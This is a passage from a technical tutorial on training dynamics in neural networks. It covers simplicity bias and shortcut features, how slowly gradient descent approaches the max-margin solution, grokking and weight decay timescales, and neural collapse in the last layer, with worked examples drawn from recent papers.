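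### Simple and available features

Sometimes the shortcut, whatever its size, is simpler than the stable feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which one feature separates the classes with a single cut, while others place them in alternating bands that take several cuts to separate. Every feature predicted the label perfectly. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one. Its performance fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled and didn't change when all the complex features were.

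They found the same pattern when they joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) takes the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as the network's most important features, and finds that networks trained on these images do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore learn a feature that has no visible effect on its ordinary predictions.

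Shah and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the margin account, because a network that used every feature would keep its inputs further from the decision boundary. That distance is a margin in input space, but the max-margin theorems concern scores relative to the size of the weights. Alternating bands can require much larger weights than a single cut, so a solution can have a large margin relative to its weights even though its inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

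Their own proof covers only a small, fixed number of training steps. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity cannot explain a preference between two features that are both linear, as in their model.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another of Shah's experiments, the simple feature alone could reach 95% accuracy and each complex feature alone could reach 100%. The networks still ignored the complex features. They scored up to 99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on new data, apparently because they had memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassifies.

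In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They varied availability by enlarging a feature or obscuring it with nonlinear transformations. Networks often relied more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, the area an object covered had a similar effect. Removing patches of the background or its colour made classifiers better at recognizing birds on misleading backgrounds.

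They also found that linear models are almost unbiased. This result differs from the two-feature example because their features predicted the label at most 90% of the time and the classes overlapped, so no linear model could fit every training example. The loss then reaches its minimum at finite weights, so the norm doesn't affect which solution is learned, and enlarging a feature only makes its weight smaller.

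### Shortcuts without margin maximization

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the margin cannot be the only major cause of shortcut reliance, because shortcuts persist when the loss does not reward large margins. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. One can then split the output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the network learns each at its own rate.

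In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. A linear network learns the patterns that correspond to these large clusters first, because they have the largest eigenvalues. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a related result for images of coloured digits, where differences between the two colours account for 25% of all the variation.

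The advantage can last until the end of training. Suppose the centres of the clusters are perpendicular to one another. With squared loss, the final weight along the centre of cluster i is, apart from its sign,

πᵢmᵢ / (V + πᵢmᵢ²),

where πᵢ is the cluster's share of the data, mᵢ is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, the cluster's share cancels out. If V is 0.5 and both centres are at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09.

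Strong margin control does not remove this difference. When λ is large, all scores are close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line. Apart from a constant, the loss with the squared-score penalty is then approximately

λ(f(x) − y/(4λ))².

This is squared loss with a small target, so it leads to the same balance between features. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a small ReLU network on four clusters. As they strengthened the penalty, the network's decision boundary moved to the one that squared loss produces.

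These results are compatible with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes that the stable feature has no noise. With unlimited data and squared loss, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time contributes v/0.45 times as much as a stable feature of size 1 with random noise of variance v. The shortcut therefore contributes nothing when v is zero and more than half of the total when v exceeds 0.45. At v = 0.45, the stable feature alone would still predict the label more accurately (93%) than the shortcut (90%).

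Making the shortcut larger or smaller would not change this ratio. The model uses the shortcut because it helps average out the noise, so the wrong solution fits the data best, as with the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images.

The evidence from real images is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the leading eigenfunctions matched what Lim and colleagues call shortcut labels better than they matched the true labels. But the team had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, which guaranteed part of the agreement between the network and the shortcut.

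The margin therefore explains the most when the stable feature is almost noiseless, the model can fit every example and training runs for long enough. It then predicts the final balance between features, including how the norm and memorizable noise affect it. The table above allows a rough estimate for real images and text. With group labels for tuning, the best margin-control loss removed 37% of the worst-group error on CelebA, 33% on Waterbirds and 25% on CivilComments. Choosing the best of four losses inflates these figures, and the penalty may also work by slowing the learning of the dominant feature, as Pezeshki and colleagues suggest. However, some of the remaining error has nothing to do with shortcuts. The margin is probably a substantial cause of shortcut reliance on these tasks, but not the only one.

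An analyst can check whether margin maximization contributes to shortcut reliance in a particular task by retraining with several strengths of margin control and testing each model on conflict examples. If the errors persist at every strength, cleaner measurements of the stable feature or more varied counterexamples are more likely to help than further changes to the loss.

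## Judging whether training ran long enough to reach its limit

The max-margin theorems describe the solution that training approaches in the limit, but a run that stops early may have learned a different one. In the two-feature example, gradient descent starting from the stable-only model classifies the conflict example correctly at first but incorrectly later. To use the limit as a prediction, an analyst needs to know how quickly training approaches it.

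### How slowly the direction settles

For linear models, Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance between the direction of the weights and its limit shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps. For a few unusual datasets, their bound is slightly weaker, log log t / log t. At the 1/log t rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so a tiny loss does not mean that the direction has settled.

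Both rates appear in the run that starts from the stable-only weights (0, 3). The table uses a step size of 0.1. The shortcut's share of the training score approaches 0.90.

| Steps | Training loss | Shortcut's share | Distance from 0.90 | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.0, right |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.6, right |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.1, wrong |
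| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.70 | 0.20 | −5.7, wrong |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.80 | 0.10 | −16.7, wrong |

The answer to the conflict example changes after about 840 steps. From then on, the limit predicts the answer correctly, but after a million steps the shortcut's share is still smaller than the limit predicts. How close training has to get to its limit therefore depends on what the analyst wants to predict.

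Soudry and colleagues saw similar slow changes in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on validation images, which were not used for training, fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because growing weights increase the confidence of the remaining wrong predictions. For linear models, they proved that the validation loss eventually grows like log t if the max-margin solution gets even one validation example wrong. They therefore advise using the validation error, rather than either loss, to decide when to stop training.

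### Larger steps and weight decay

Gradient descent slows down because the gradient vanishes as the scores grow. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, compensated for this by making the step size inversely proportional to the gradient. For linear models with exponential loss, they proved that the margin then approaches its maximum at a rate of log t/√t. At this rate, a run of a million steps would have to be about five times as long to halve the remaining distance, compared with a million times as long at a fixed step size.

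In the two-feature run, weight decay instead shrinks the part of the weights that keeps them away from the limit. This part lies along (−1, 3). Moving in that direction leaves the training score 3w₁ + w₂ unchanged, so without weight decay this part keeps its original size and matters less only because the rest of the weights grow. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size.

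With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this part halves every 693 steps. The model starts to get the conflict example wrong after about 290 steps instead of 840, and after 5,000 steps the shortcut's share is within 0.004 of its limit.

Weight decay can also move the limit. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed amount of weight decay, the solution with the lowest loss is generally not the max-margin solution, although the two agree as the decay tends to zero. In the two-feature example, they agree exactly because there is only one distinct training example.

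Large steps also speed up training for linear classifiers with weight decay on separable data, as Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) showed in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*. With small steps, gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Larger steps make the loss go up and down along the way, but reduce this to roughly √κ. If κ is 10,000, that is on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

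### Grokking

In grokking, a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. It is a useful test case because the early and late solutions give different answers. Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in 2022, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiments. A two-layer transformer learns addition modulo 97 from a random half of the 9,409 possible sums. It soon gets all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the other half stays low for a long time before rising sharply.

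In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with a simpler network of 1,024 hidden ReLUs. They trained it on 40% of the sums by full-batch gradient descent, with a step size of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001. The network fitted the training sums within a million steps, while its test accuracy was still close to random guessing. Test accuracy jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump, but excessive weight decay eventually ruined the fit to the training data.

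Their theory attributes the delay to a change in implicit bias. It covers smooth homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow with weak weight decay. The starting weights are ordinary weights multiplied by a large number α, and they are arranged so that every output is initially zero.

When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction produces a large change in the outputs, so the network can fit the training data while that direction barely moves. In this early phase, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights. It learns the max-margin solution for those features, called the kernel solution after the neural tangent kernel.

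Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt). After a time of about

(1/λ) log α,

the shrinking has cancelled the factor α. Tiny changes in direction are no longer enough to fit the data, so the network has to change direction substantially. It then approaches a KKT point of its own margin problem. The switch is sharp. For any small positive c and large enough α, the network still has the kernel solution at (1 − c) times this time, and it comes close to a KKT point before (1 + c) times this time.

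Time here is the step size times the number of steps, so the delay in steps scales with 1/(ηλ). In the modular addition experiment, 1/(ηλ) is five million, which is consistent with a jump around ten million steps. The agreement is only rough, because the proof excludes ReLUs.

### When the late solution is worse

The theory does not imply that the late solution is better. For two-layer diagonal networks, the kernel solution has the largest Euclidean margin, while the late phase favours the largest sum-norm margin. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 256 examples with 100,000 features, only three of which determined the label. The network grokked on this data, which suits a sum-norm solution because such a solution uses few features.

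They then generated 32 examples with a wide gap between the classes in a direction spread over many features. The network first reached 100% test accuracy, but after much longer training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

The same thing could happen in the earlier example with one shortcut feature and ten stable features, where the Euclidean solution, but not the sum-norm solution, gets the conflict example right. If it reached the largest margin, a diagonal network with large starting weights and weak weight decay would therefore get that example right in the early phase and wrong in the late phase. Stopping early would be safer here, but in modular addition it would leave the network with a solution that fails on new sums.

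### Numerical errors that stop training

Without weight decay, the late phase can take too long to reach in practice. Lyu and colleagues repeated the modular addition experiment without it, increasing the step size as the loss fell to cover more training time. The network eventually generalized, but test accuracy rose gradually as training time increased from 10^100 to 10^10,000, which no run with a constant step size could reach.

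Rounding errors can also stop training before it reaches its limit. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to softmax in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Softmax adds up the exponentials of a network's scores to turn the scores into probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So once the correct class's score leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the gradient for that score becomes zero too. In the two-feature run, the score reaches 16 after about nine million steps, so a softmax version in 32-bit arithmetic would have this problem long before the last row of the table.

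The team trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when numerical errors set in. With 64-bit arithmetic, the errors set in later. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand stopped generalization in much the same way.

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Networks trained with it grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. But StableMax may change the solution that training tends towards, because its loss lacks the exponential tail that the max-margin theorems assume. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay is unnecessary for grokking, but not that the networks reached the largest margin.

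Prieto and colleagues also explain why the scores grow so large. After a network fits the training data, its gradient lines up closely with its weights, as the margin theorems predict for homogeneous networks. Most of each step then makes the weights longer without changing any prediction. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient and keeps only the part perpendicular to the weights:

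∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

With it, a small transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Much of the delay in grokking may therefore be time spent increasing the network's confidence in correct answers.

### Predicting the delay

Several studies from 2026 try to predict when a network will grok. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division in 384 configurations. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For these, the number of steps to reach it was roughly proportional to

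H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network and D is the fraction of all examples used for training. Doubling the training data made generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% with interactions between the variables.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the weights instead. They assume that the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one and that weight decay has to shrink the weights from one to the other. The delay after memorization is then proportional to

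(1/ηλ) log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

for stochastic gradient descent, where θ_mem and θ_post are the weights at memorization and after grokking. AdamW can shrink the weights faster. With ηλ = 0.001 and squared norms that differ by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5, as in their experiments, this gives about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, apart from a constant factor. At the moment of memorization, their method predicts the remaining delay with an average error of 35%.

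*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a similar rule for linear models with squared loss. Moving the weights in some directions, such as (−1, 3) in the two-feature example, changes predictions on new inputs but not on training inputs. Only weight decay acts along these directions, so the time to settle is about (1 − β)/(ηλ) multiplied by a logarithm of the starting distance, where β is the momentum. This applies when weight decay is added to the gradient. If the optimizer applies it separately, momentum does not speed it up, so with β = 0.9 settling takes about ten times as long.

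| Study | Setting | Weight decay needed for most runs to grok | Effect of weight decay λ on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | Networks with two hidden layers | About 1.0 | Time to grok ∝ λ^(−0.64) |
| Verma (2026), *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* | Small transformers | About 0.016 | Time to grok ∝ λ^(−0.76) |
| Truong and colleagues | Modular arithmetic | No single value | Delay ∝ λ^(−1) |
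| Kim | Modular addition | No single value | Delay ∝ λ^(−1) |

The exponents may differ partly because the studies measure different periods. Kataria and Verma measure from the start of training, so they include the time needed to memorize the training data, which weight decay doesn't necessarily shorten. Truong and colleagues measure only the delay after memorization.

The weight decay thresholds differ by a factor of about 60. Kataria suggests that below about 1.0, memorizing solutions are stable however long training continues. But some networks grokked at 0.1, and training stopped at 150,000 steps, so the others might have grokked later. Verma says the smaller threshold applies to a fixed training length. The threshold also varies with architecture. Verma found 0.051 for a simple feedforward network and 0.014 for Mamba, a sequence model without attention, so a threshold from one kind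 of network can't be assumed to hold for another.

The time scale 1/(ηλ) seems to carry over better. Verma's transformers grokked after about 1,090 epochs, or roughly 10,000 steps, at a weight decay of 0.1, where 1/(ηλ) is also 10,000. At a weight decay of 2.0, they grokked after about 800 steps, where 1/(ηλ) is 500.

### Disagreements about the cause

The main disagreement is over whether grokking requires the weights to shrink. Kataria tracked the weight norm across a noticeable delay in 14 runs, and it fell in all of them, to a median of 42% of its value at memorization. Truong and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, which include weight decay, a delayed transition requires the generalizing solution to have the smaller norm. But the StableMax networks, which had no weight decay, grokked while their norms grew. Although this doesn't contradict the theorem, it shows that grokking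 doesn't always require a smaller norm.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a model in which weight decay can prevent grokking. The label depends on one weak feature of size ε, but the network can also use d noise features to fit the n training examples. The noise weights adjust quickly, so training accuracy rises early. The weight on the useful feature is a product of two learned numbers and grows slowly, over a time of order 1/ε. The network can therefore grok without weight decay if d is smaller than n.

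With weight decay and squared loss, the useful feature's contribution to the score ends at

1 − λ/(εq),

or at zero if this is negative, where q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 reduces the useful feature's contribution to zero. In this case, training for longer would not help.

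Tian and colleagues look for the cause of grokking in the training data. They argue that grokking happens when the region of weight settings with low training loss only partly overlaps the region with low validation loss, and training reaches the first region well before the overlap. To test this, they kept each pair of sums such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 on the same side of the split between training and validation examples. They left the optimizer, hyperparameters and number of training examples unchanged, and validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

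This shows that the choice of training examples can prevent grokking, but a simpler explanation is that the symmetric split effectively gives the network less information to learn from. It contains only half of the pairs, while a random half of the sums contains at least one version of about three-quarters of them. Kataria found that time to grok is very sensitive to the amount of data.

A network that generalizes may later stop doing so. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, and four of them reached high test accuracy but later lost it. This happened to two of the five with a weight decay of 1.0 and none of the five with a weight decay of 0.1. Verma cites a similar late collapse reported by Prakash and Martin. These could be cases of misgrokking, but no experiment has shown that a change from one margin solution to another caused them.

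### Applying this to language models

Large language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once and do not fit it exactly, so pretraining does not normally enter the terminal phase. Weight decay still matters in pretraining for other reasons. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work in which it increased the effective learning rate and prevented numerical problems in low-precision training.

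Fine-tuning on a small dataset is different because the model may see the same examples many times and learn to reproduce all of them. The theorems are then more relevant, but the run may still be far from the limits they describe. Suppose a model fits its data after 500 steps and training continues to step 2,000. At the rate for linear models, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks by only about 18%.

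Weight decay is unlikely to bring a fine-tuning run to its limit. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01, the decay timescale 1/(ηλ) is ten million steps, so 2,000 steps of decay shrink the weights by only 0.02%. The run also starts from large pretrained weights and may change their direction only slightly, which resembles the early phase in the theory of Lyu and colleagues more than the late one. This is only an analogy, because their theorem does not cover transformers or pretrained weights, but it suggests that the starting model and the early steps of fine-tuning often matter more than the max-margin limit.

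### A checklist for training length

1. **Training error.** Check whether the model gets every training example right, apart from examples with known wrong labels. For a language model, this means checking whether each target token has the highest score. This is impossible if the same prompt appears with different answers.
2. **Normalized margin.** Plot it against the logarithm of the number of steps, because slow growth looks flat on an ordinary scale. In the two-feature run without weight decay, the margin is 1.93 after 1,000 steps and 2.65 after a million, and its limit is 3.16.
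3. **Weight norm.** With weight decay, a norm that is still falling suggests that the solution may still change. Multiply ηλ by the number of steps since the model fitted the data. If the result is well below 1, weight decay has had little time to act. If the norm is growing without weight decay, check that rounding errors have not set the gradients to zero.
4. **Conflict examples.** Test several checkpoints, each with about twice as many steps as the last. If the answers are still changing, the final checkpoint is not a reliable guide to longer training. If they are stable, a late change is still possible, especially when ηλ multiplied by the number of steps is small.

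## Reading the last layer through neural collapse

Neural collapse is a symmetric pattern that develops in the last layer during the terminal phase of training. It is one of the easiest endpoint properties to check because measuring it requires only the training data and their labels. It can show how far training has progressed, but it is a much weaker guide to which input features the network relies on, because the pattern depends mainly on the labels.

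### The four properties

Let h be the last-layer features of an input, μₖ the average of h over the training examples of class k, and μ the average of the K class means. The centred class mean is mₖ = μₖ − μ. The output layer has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class, and its score for class k is wₖ·h + bₖ.

Papyan, Han and Donoho found four properties in image classifiers trained on classes of equal size. Researchers refer to them as NC1 to NC4.

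| Property | What happens late in training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, within-class collapse | h → μₖ for every training example of class k | average ‖h − μₖ‖² divided by average ‖mₖ‖² |
| NC2, symmetric class means | The mₖ become equally long, and the cosine between any two tends to −1/(K − 1) | ‖G/‖G‖ − (I − J/K)/√(K − 1)‖ |
| NC3, alignment | Each wₖ points in the direction of mₖ | ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖ |
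| NC4, nearest-mean rule | The class with the highest score is the one whose μₖ is closest to h | Share of examples on which the two rules disagree |

M and W are the matrices with rows mₖ and wₖ, and G contains the dot products of the centred class means. I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and the size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm. Every measure is zero when collapse is complete. If examples lie at an average squared distance of 0.3 from their class means, and the class means lie at a squared distance of 3 from the centre, NC1 is 0.1.

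Papers define these measures in slightly different ways, and the difference can matter. A common version of NC1 is

(1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, Σ_B is that of the class means, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † is the pseudo-inverse. This version counts variation only along the directions that separate the class means. Suppose two class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the examples in each class vary by ±1 in the second coordinate. The ratio in the table is 1, but the pseudo-inverse version is 0. The second coordinate could represent the background of a photograph, so an analyst who wants to know whether the last layer still contains such information should use the ratio.

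The covariance matrices can also be too large to store. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating the trace from random vectors z, because the average of zᵀAz over such vectors equals the trace of a matrix A. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, this reduced memory use from 150 GiB to about 2.3 MiB.

In practice the measures level off above zero, and there is no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each measure with its value at the start of training and with the smallest value in any of the paper's runs. It also finds that NC4 holds whenever training accuracy is close to 100%, whatever the values of the other measures, so NC4 adds little information.

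### The arrangement for four classes

With four classes, the centred class means point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. One way to write them is (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). They add up to zero, and each has length √3. The dot product of any two is −1, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5°.

The average cosine c between different vectors in a set of K unit vectors is at least −1/(K − 1), because the squared length of their sum, K + K(K − 1)c, cannot be negative. For four vectors, this limit is −1/3. In the symmetric arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1). This arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the class means are almost perpendicular.

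### Why the pattern arises

The usual explanation is the unconstrained-features model, which treats the features of each training example as numbers that the optimizer can adjust directly. The model leaves out the inputs and all the earlier layers, so the optimizer chooses only the features and the output weights. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on their squared size.

In this model, for any given output weights, the best features for an example depend only on its label. The penalty makes those features unique, so all the examples of a class end up at the same point. The penalty also favours alignment between wₖ and h, because for vectors of given lengths, the score wₖ·h is largest when they point in the same direction.

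The equal angles come from the limit on the average cosine. Suppose the centred class means all have length r and the aligned weight vectors all have length s. The right class's score then exceeds a wrong class's score by a lead of rs(1 − cosine), and the average lead cannot exceed rsK/(K − 1). Cross-entropy loss rises more when one lead shrinks than it falls when another grows by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when every lead equals that limit, which is 4rs/3 for four classes. Full proofs also show that equal lengths are best.

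This argument doesn't depend on what the inputs look like. It also leaves out how hard it is for a real network to turn particular inputs into particular features, so the best solution for the whole network could be different.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, showed that this difference disappears in very deep residual networks and transformers with normalization layers and weight decay. As the number of blocks L grows, every setting of the weights that minimizes the penalized loss comes close to complete collapse. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks.

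Depth helps because each residual block only has to make a small change. Suppose a one-dimensional network multiplies its input by 1 + x in each of L blocks and has to multiply it by e² in total. Setting x = 2/L is nearly enough, and the sum of the squared weights is then 4/L, which is 0.4 for ten blocks and 0.04 for 100. A deep network can therefore move the features of each training example almost anywhere while keeping the sum of its squared weights small.

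This reasoning works for blocks with one linear layer. With two per block, the total penalty does not shrink with depth, and the proof requires the weight decay on the earlier layers to weaken as the network gets deeper. The theorem also describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. In experiments on images and film reviews, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs, and collapse became stronger with depth.

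This result implies that in deeper networks, and as training gets closer to the optimum, the inputs affect the arrangement of the last layer less, so an analyst can learn less from that arrangement about the features the network uses.

### How the optimizer changes the pattern

The way an optimizer applies weight decay affects how completely the last layer collapses. Coupled weight decay adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient, so Adam rescales the decay along with the rest of the gradient. Decoupled weight decay, which AdamW uses, shrinks the weights directly. Zhao and colleagues compared the two in about 3,900 training runs with six optimizers, mostly on small image datasets.

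They added a measure called NC0, which is the squared length of the sum of the class weight vectors, divided by K. It must tend to zero under full collapse because the weight vectors align with the centred class means, which add up to zero.

With cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the K weight vectors also sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities sum to 1. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, only weight decay can therefore change the sum of the weight vectors, and it multiplies that sum by 1 − ηλ at every step. This part of collapse takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), as does the delay in grokking.

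Sign descent breaks the cancellation because it moves all K weights by the same amount. If the gradient is negative for one class and positive for the other K − 1, one weight rises by a step and the others each fall by a step, so their sum falls by K − 2 steps instead of staying the same. In a simplified model with fixed, fully collapsed features, Zhao and colleagues proved that NC0 tends to (K − 2)²/λ² under sign descent with decoupled weight decay. The limit is 640,000 for ten classes and λ = 0.01. This obstacle to collapse disappears with two classes, where the limit is zero. With coupled weight decay, the decay term can reverse the signs, and NC0 returns to zero under a suitable learning-rate schedule.

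Sign descent is a special case of Adam, so the proof suggests a reason AdamW behaves differently, but it does not establish that reason for real networks. The table gives the results for a small residual network trained on pictures of clothing.

| Optimizer | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
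| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Better settings removed the gap for stochastic gradient descent, as the theory predicts, but not for AdamW. AdamW's best run shows that the properties need not appear together. Its NC1 of 0.01 and NC2 of 0.14 were as low as any other optimizer's, but its NC0 was 8.09 and its NC3 was 0.49.

Incomplete collapse did little harm to accuracy. Moving from AdamW to Adam in small steps, with the total weight decay fixed, smoothly improved most of the collapse measures but barely changed validation accuracy on handwritten digits. Weak collapse in a network trained with AdamW may therefore be only an effect of the optimizer.

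### Colour detectors and shape detectors

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, blue squares, green triangles and yellow stars, each with its own label. One network could detect colour and place each colour at a corner of the tetrahedron, while another could detect shape and place each shape at the matching corner. Both networks would compute the same features for every training example, so all their collapse measures would be the same.

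A red square distinguishes the two networks, because the colour detector places it with the red circles and the shape detector places it with the blue squares. In both networks it lies exactly on a class mean, so its distance from the nearest mean would not show that it is unusual. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, make the more general point that a network can collapse its training data perfectly and still send new examples to the wrong class means.

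Counterexamples in the training data do not always prevent this. In the earlier problem with one memorized counterexample, the largest-margin model gives every training example in a class the same score. If we treat the score as a one-dimensional last layer, the model is completely collapsed, but it still misclassifies new counterexamples.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

Collapse on the training set is distinct from collapse on new examples, and Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran examined both in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. According to Hill and colleagues, the paper classified collapse as an optimization phenomenon that occurs on the training set but not on held-out data. Han and colleagues report that the paper also found that features which collapse strongly on test data transfer poorly to related tasks.

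An extreme case illustrates the transfer result. If a network trained to separate animals from vehicles collapsed completely on new photographs, every cat and dog would have the same features, so no later classifier could separate them using that layer. Similarly, a colour detector that had collapsed on new examples would have discarded shape, and retraining the output layer could not recover it.

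So more collapse on new data can be good for the original task and bad for others. Neither version of the measurement shows whether the network would classify a red square by colour or by shape, unless the new data include such examples.

### Two experiments on grokking

Grokking separates memorization from generalization in time, so researchers can see which geometric changes accompany each. Two 2025 studies did this and reached different conclusions about neural collapse.

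Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. They measured collapse by comparing, for each pair of classes, the spread within the classes with the distance between their means. Collapse began while the network was still memorizing, but flatness appeared only when test accuracy rose.

To suppress collapse, they then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewarded spread within classes and small distances between class means. Collapse began briefly and then reversed, and the angles between class means moved far from the symmetric arrangement, but training and validation accuracy were unaffected. This is good evidence that image classifiers can generalize without collapse.

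When sharp solutions were rewarded to prevent flatness, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% at best. Accuracy jumped when the reward was removed after 200 epochs, which resembles grokking. The paper concludes that flatness is potentially necessary for generalization.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, the networks with the sharpness reward still reached 38%, compared with about 43% at best, so they kept most of the performance. Han and colleagues also note that the reward conflicts with cross-entropy loss, because the reward has an effect only while the network's predictions are uncertain. Some of the damage may therefore come from interference with ordinary learning.

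Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give collapse a larger role. Their starting point is a bound on the error for new examples. With two classes, let m be the distance from a class's true mean to the decision boundary and V the variance of the features around that mean. Both refer to all possible examples of the class, after dividing the features by their largest length. If the mean is on the correct side, the error rate for the class is at most

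V / (V + m²).

With m = 1, reducing V from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 20% to about 1%. They also proved that the variance on the training set approaches the variance on new examples as the number of training examples per class grows.

Grokking is delayed because fitting the training data and shrinking the variance happen on different time scales. For gradient descent on squared loss, under conditions on the architecture and the starting weights, fitting the data takes time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Shrinking the variance takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay, as in the theory of Lyu and colleagues.

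The experiments used handwritten digits and unusually large starting weights. The variance fell when test accuracy rose rather than when the network fitted the training data, and both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. In one run, test accuracy reached 88% after 100,000 steps.

These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. The bound shows that a small variance is enough for a low error when the class means are well placed, but it doesn't rule out networks that generalize with a large variance. The disagreement about timing may come from differences in the tasks or the measures. Han and colleagues divided the variance by the distance between class means, while Sakamoto and Sato divided it by the largest feature length, so the latter measure can be low even when all the classes have merged into a single point.

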